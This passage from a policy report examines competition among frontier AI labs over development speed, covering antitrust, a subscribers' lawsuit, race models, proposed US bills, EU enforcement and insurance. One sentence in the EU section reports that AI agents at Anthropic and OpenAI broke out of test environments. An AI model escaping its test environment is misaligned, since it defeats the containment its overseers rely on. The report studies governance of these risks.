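Other politicians oppose any exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers anonymously in November without saying how many held each view, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

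Some of the experts thought the courts could already tell genuine safety work from a cartel. The most common answer was that companies needed no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One pointed out that industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another objected to asking the agencies to balance safety against competition, since the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the agencies know little about safety. A third, who thought the big AI companies had shown they lacked the right incentives, wanted the government to regulate them directly.

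Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". There is reason for suspicion, since the companies can already do most kinds of safety work together, and an exemption would most benefit the market leaders, which gain most if nobody overtakes them. But the law is still a real obstacle to the form of cooperation that would slow development most.

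Guidance would help with the less risky forms of cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to write new ones, as a former general counsel of the commission notes in a submission published by the Mercatus Center. New guidelines could state that companies may compare safety tests and report accidents to one another, and could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause. They could not change what the courts have decided about safety as a defence.

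### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

According to Huamani, the subscribers say that the companies reached the agreement largely in public, through Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies that day. The lawsuit treats the statement that AI company employees signed in July as an earlier stage of the plan. The subscribers object to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

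The subscribers' first difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a case about telephone companies, that a plaintiff has to present facts suggesting that rivals agreed to behave alike, and that similar behavior alone isn't enough. The chief executives praised an essay, but their public replies set no limit on how fast their companies would develop AI. The second difficulty is that US law generally protects rivals that jointly ask the government for new rules, which was a large part of what the July statement and the essay did. The coal ruling is more encouraging for the subscribers because it accepted public commitments as part of the evidence. But the court in California doesn't have to follow it, and the states in the coal case had also pointed to meetings and votes.

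The second difficulty is showing harm. METR's November report found that AI development at Anthropic had sped up compared with a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that subscribers were getting less because of a slowdown. Anthropic later postponed training its next model, but it presented this as its own decision. The subscribers would have a stronger case if several companies announced delays of the same length at about the same time.

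Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. If a judge lets it proceed, the companies may have to hand over private messages about the pace of development, and a nationwide group of subscribers could claim very large damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to discuss a slowdown with its rivals, even in the safety meetings that the law probably allows.

The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, is also worried about AI, which he said "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety. His clients and Amodei could both accept a law that made every company slow down. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. In June 2026, however, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

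## How far the environmental record carries over to AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI companies that race to cut spending on safety with companies that pollute, since both practices can leave the companies and the public worse off. The comparison broadly holds, but most of the conditions that helped environmental agreements work are less favorable in AI.

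| Feature | In AI | Easier or harder? | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | About five leading companies | Easier | DuPont alone made up to a quarter of the world's CFCs |
| Who bears the harm | The public, and the companies too in a catastrophe | Easier for catastrophes only | Responsible Care members' pollution mostly hurt other people |
| Visibility of a breach | Mostly hidden inside the company | Harder | Satellites showed new clearings in the Amazon |
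| Gain from defecting alone | Possibly a lasting lead | Harder | A soy trader would have gained only a little extra soy |
| Substitutes | Existing models, for a while | Harder | DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs |
| Outside enforcers | Few in the US, stronger in the EU | Harder so far | The EU gave each carmaker a binding limit |
| Foreign rivals | Chinese companies outside any American rule | Harder | The Montreal trade ban gave outsiders a reason to join |
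| Whether harm can be undone | Possibly not | Harder | The ozone layer is recovering |

The small number of companies is AI's main advantage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, compared with about 180 members of Responsible Care and nearly 1,300 participants in 33/50. One agency could inspect them all. But even two rivals can waste much of what they are competing for, as Karpoff's two boats showed.

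AI companies also have a stake in preventing a catastrophe, which would hurt them along with everyone else. They have less at stake in smaller harms, such as fraud against people who never bought a model. Even in a catastrophe, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Askell and colleagues note that a company may therefore give too little weight to a disaster that would cost the public many times that amount.

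Breaches are much harder to detect in AI. Scientists could measure illegal CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission, and they still took about five years to report it. Satellites can't show what a company is training, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far stronger than the ones they sell.

The gain from breaking an agreement is uncertain. A lead can bring customers, data and scarce talent, and better AI models help to build the next ones. But Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that in many industries this has been worth more than arriving first. If the same is true of AI, companies have less reason to race than most models of the problem imply.

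A company that holds back its next model can keep selling its current one and use the chips it saves to serve more customers. These sales are a substitute of sorts for sales of the new model, but they protect the company's income only as long as rivals hold back too. DuPont's replacements for CFCs became more valuable once every country had to give up CFCs.

Foreign competition makes the problem harder still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and that racing would increase other dangers, including nuclear instability. Both may be right, because governments can race even if they are mistaken about what winning would bring. American limits on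 chip exports slow China down, but they include no exemption for countries that join a treaty, which was the most useful feature of the Montreal trade ban.

Finally, Ostrom's communities could forgive a first offence because taking water out of turn did no lasting damage. If a company lost control of a very capable AI, there might be no later chance to punish the company or learn from the mistake.

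*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) combines features like these into an index that ranks AI as a harder problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan chose the score for each feature, so the ranking reflects one person's judgement.

### Five factors that help rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety.

1. High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
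2. Shared upside: they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
4. Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.
5. Shared downside: they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 0 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets −6 and its careless rival gets 8. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* can expect 16*p* − 6 from being careful and 8*p* from being careless, so it is careful only if *p* is above 75%.

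Changing the payoffs changes how much trust the companies need. 50% is enough if the careful company would lose only 2 when its rival cheats, or if each company would lose 4 when both are careless. But if a company gains 12 instead of 8 by exploiting a careful rival, no amount of trust is enough, and the companies are in the same position as the firms on the lake.

The more successful environmental agreements relied on changing countries' incentives. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban reduced the advantage of staying out, and its ratification threshold reduced the risk to countries that joined early. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead limited their risk by making some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do. This protects each company but gives its rivals less reason to trust that it will hold back.

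Two features of AI could make cooperation especially difficult. Closely matched companies have more to gain from a small increase in speed. And if progress came in a sudden leap, the first company to make it could gain so much that later retaliation wouldn't matter.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot by reaching the market first. They answer that regulators, courts and customers have made it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. Drug companies therefore don't have to rely on trust in one another.

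### A race for a prize

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, a developer that spends less on safety moves ahead, which gives the others a reason to do the same. The leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind.

Gan (2026) quantifies such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs go through a "takeoff", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize, such as market leadership. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

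Slowing down gives safety research more time, which makes each later stage less dangerous, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the first effect is larger, so a month of delay reduces the total danger. Gan measures danger as hazard, which adds up month by month. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

How much must another month of delay reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it? Gan calls this amount the lab's hurdle. For a racing lab it is

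*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- *N* is the number of labs, which is 3, so each lab has *N* − 1 = 2 rivals.
- *r* is the cost of waiting for money, 0.25% a month or 3% a year.
- *κ* is how much a head start improves the odds of winning. At 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which is 0.5.

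Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and no lab's odds change. They lose only *r* by delaying, so as a group they accept another month of delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%.

A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, because its two rivals bear the rest. The same month therefore has to cut the hazard by three times as much to be worthwhile to the lab, or *Nr* = 0.75%. This part is an ordinary commons problem, like that of Hardin's herdsman, who ignored most of the overgrazing for the same reason.

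The contest for the prize adds much more to the hurdle. A month's delay lowers a lab's odds of winning, which reduces its expected earnings by 2.5%. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, this figure also has to be tripled, to 7.5%. The total hurdle is then about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
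|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same labs without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

AI labs are racing for a prize that one of them will win, whereas a pure commons has no such prize. Hardin's herdsman earns the same from an extra cow whether he adds it before or after his neighbours add theirs. A lab that gets ahead raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' combined chance by the same amount. One lab will win however slowly they all go, so the extra speed earns the industry as a whole almost nothing. The closest environmental parallel is a fishery where boats race one another for the same fish.

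Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would achieve, or 91%. But that share depends on which of the two causes one removes first. If each lab first had to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The two causes multiply each other, so neither order is correct, and the average of the two shares is 65%.

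### What Gan's figures can and can't support

The risk figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability, then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The model therefore can't prove that a prize drives real companies. It shows that if they race this fast despite this much danger, impatience and shared risk are too weak to explain it.

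If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share of the danger falls to 69% when one removes it first and 20% when one removes it second. The average is 44%, so the ordinary commons problem accounts for more of the danger than the contest does.

The model doesn't fit if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes half the computing power a racing lab's best choice. It also doesn't fit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and shared risk alone would then lead labs to use more than half. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the figure to use in the model should probably be higher.

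The common rule in the table is also extreme. It almost stops capability research for nearly six years, partly because the model leaves out what the labs earn from customers in the meantime and what the public gains from better AI. A common rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most a year would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

One lab's restraint achieves much less. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. By the model's formula, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty.

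Without a speed limit, extra safety work also loses part of its benefit because safer labs race harder. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common speed limit as well, it would fall to 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord, which sets no speed limit.

Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the labs as much as a common rule, which is for all of them to publish their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of what it discovered. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

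### When companies can respond to one another

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time after seeing what the other has done. Safety improves steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Once they exceed it, the danger rises or stays the same as the gap between capabilities and safety widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

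In one example, each firm's profits grow by 0.5 a year more when both race than when both advance only as fast as safety does. If the yearly hazard from racing is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger and both firms race. A firm that keeps to the safe pace while its rival races gives up more growth, 1 a year, because the rival takes some of its business. Racing is therefore still the best response to a racing rival until the hazard exceeds 1.

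When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible. Both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. At 0.9, a leader that briefly slows while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

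In the middle range, two firms can keep to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. Like the ten firms on the lake, they might talk each other out of following through. They also have to notice a breach in time, because the longer a firm can keep its new models secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. A long enough delay makes the agreement collapse, unless the danger is high enough for restraint to survive any amount of secrecy.

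Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can deter each other from speeding up if they can see it happening and the danger is great enough. The two analyses disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what firms can observe and how they can respond. Fudenberg and Koh also count only lost profits, so managers who cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down more readily than the model implies.

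*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. Its model treats a catastrophe as a loss that each side suffers no matter who causes it. A company therefore sees the same danger whether or not it races, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision. This reasoning is strongest when a rival would cause the same danger anyway, and weaker if each company adds danger of its own, as in Gan's model.

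The number of companies also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more companies join the race. Gan similarly finds a 53% chance of catastrophe with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

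In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and try to win. This would explain how an executive could sincerely fear AI and still spend billions building it.

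The same threshold affects whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each company more resources increases the danger in a crowded race but reduces it when there are few companies, because they spend part of the extra on safety. In an industry with only a few competitors, a limit on chips could therefore backfire, as could a competition authority's effort to bring in new competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a company that slows down alone. If it can convince its rivals that it will stay cautious, they slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. Three labs slow down in response if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less.

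### Who could enforce a limit

A common rule needs someone to enforce it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written the day after Amodei's September essay, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wrote that only legislation could require every company to have them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December.

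| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and government can block them |
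| Limit on speed | None | None | Regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stricter state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act could produce something like Gan's common rule. Under it, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require enough human oversight to prevent AI from doing AI research entirely by itself.

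The timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff takes in Gan's scenario. The bill is also far from becoming law. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

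Any of these laws would depend on the regulator's ability to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to test models before release works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to assess every model. It adds that government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, because there are so few frontier labs. For now, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

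The EU already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research. If so, the EU could keep a dangerous model off its market but might be unable to stop an American company from building one and using it internally.

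Insurance could put pressure on companies without a regulator having to set a speed. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $10 billion and halves that chance is worth $25 billion a year to the public. The company can lose only $500 billion, so the precaution would save it just $2.5 billion a year, and the company wouldn't take it. If the law made the company insure against the full harm, its premium could fall by about $25 billion, and the precaution would pay for itself.

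Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers reduce harm when they monitor customers closely, charge more for greater risk and refuse to cover the worst risks. Some have instead set prices too low to win business, or made only superficial checks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, provided by a specialised insurer that a few major developers would ideally own jointly. Those developers would have a reason to watch one another, as Valencia's farmers did.

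No insurer could pay out $5 trillion, however, so a realistic policy would cover only part of the harm. Insurance also does not remove the reward for coming first. In Gan's model, making each lab account for the full danger of its own research sharply lowers the chance of catastrophe, to 33%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

### Whether slowing down is a good thing at all

Gan's common rule is worth enforcing only if a slowdown does more good than harm, and critics think it would do harm. A delay also postpones any benefits better AI would bring to medicine, science and living standards. If those losses outweigh the danger avoided, an agreement to slow down is more like a price cartel than a pact to filter waste, and a company that breaks it benefits the public.

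About 60 million people die every year. On the assumption most generous to the critics, advanced AI would soon prevent all these deaths, so a year's delay would mean that about 0.75% of the world's population died who could have been saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

The common rule in Gan's scenario adds 51 months, during which about 3.2% of the population would die on this assumption. That loss is small compared with a reduction of 69 percentage points in the chance of such a catastrophe. But for someone who thinks the whole risk is only 2%, a delay that long could never be worthwhile. People who also count future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

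The calculation also assumes that delay makes AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time, slowing down only prolongs the exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't require it. Amodei's case for a slowdown likewise depends on researchers being able to use the extra time well.

Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, including Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A speed limit could protect those companies even if it also reduced the danger.
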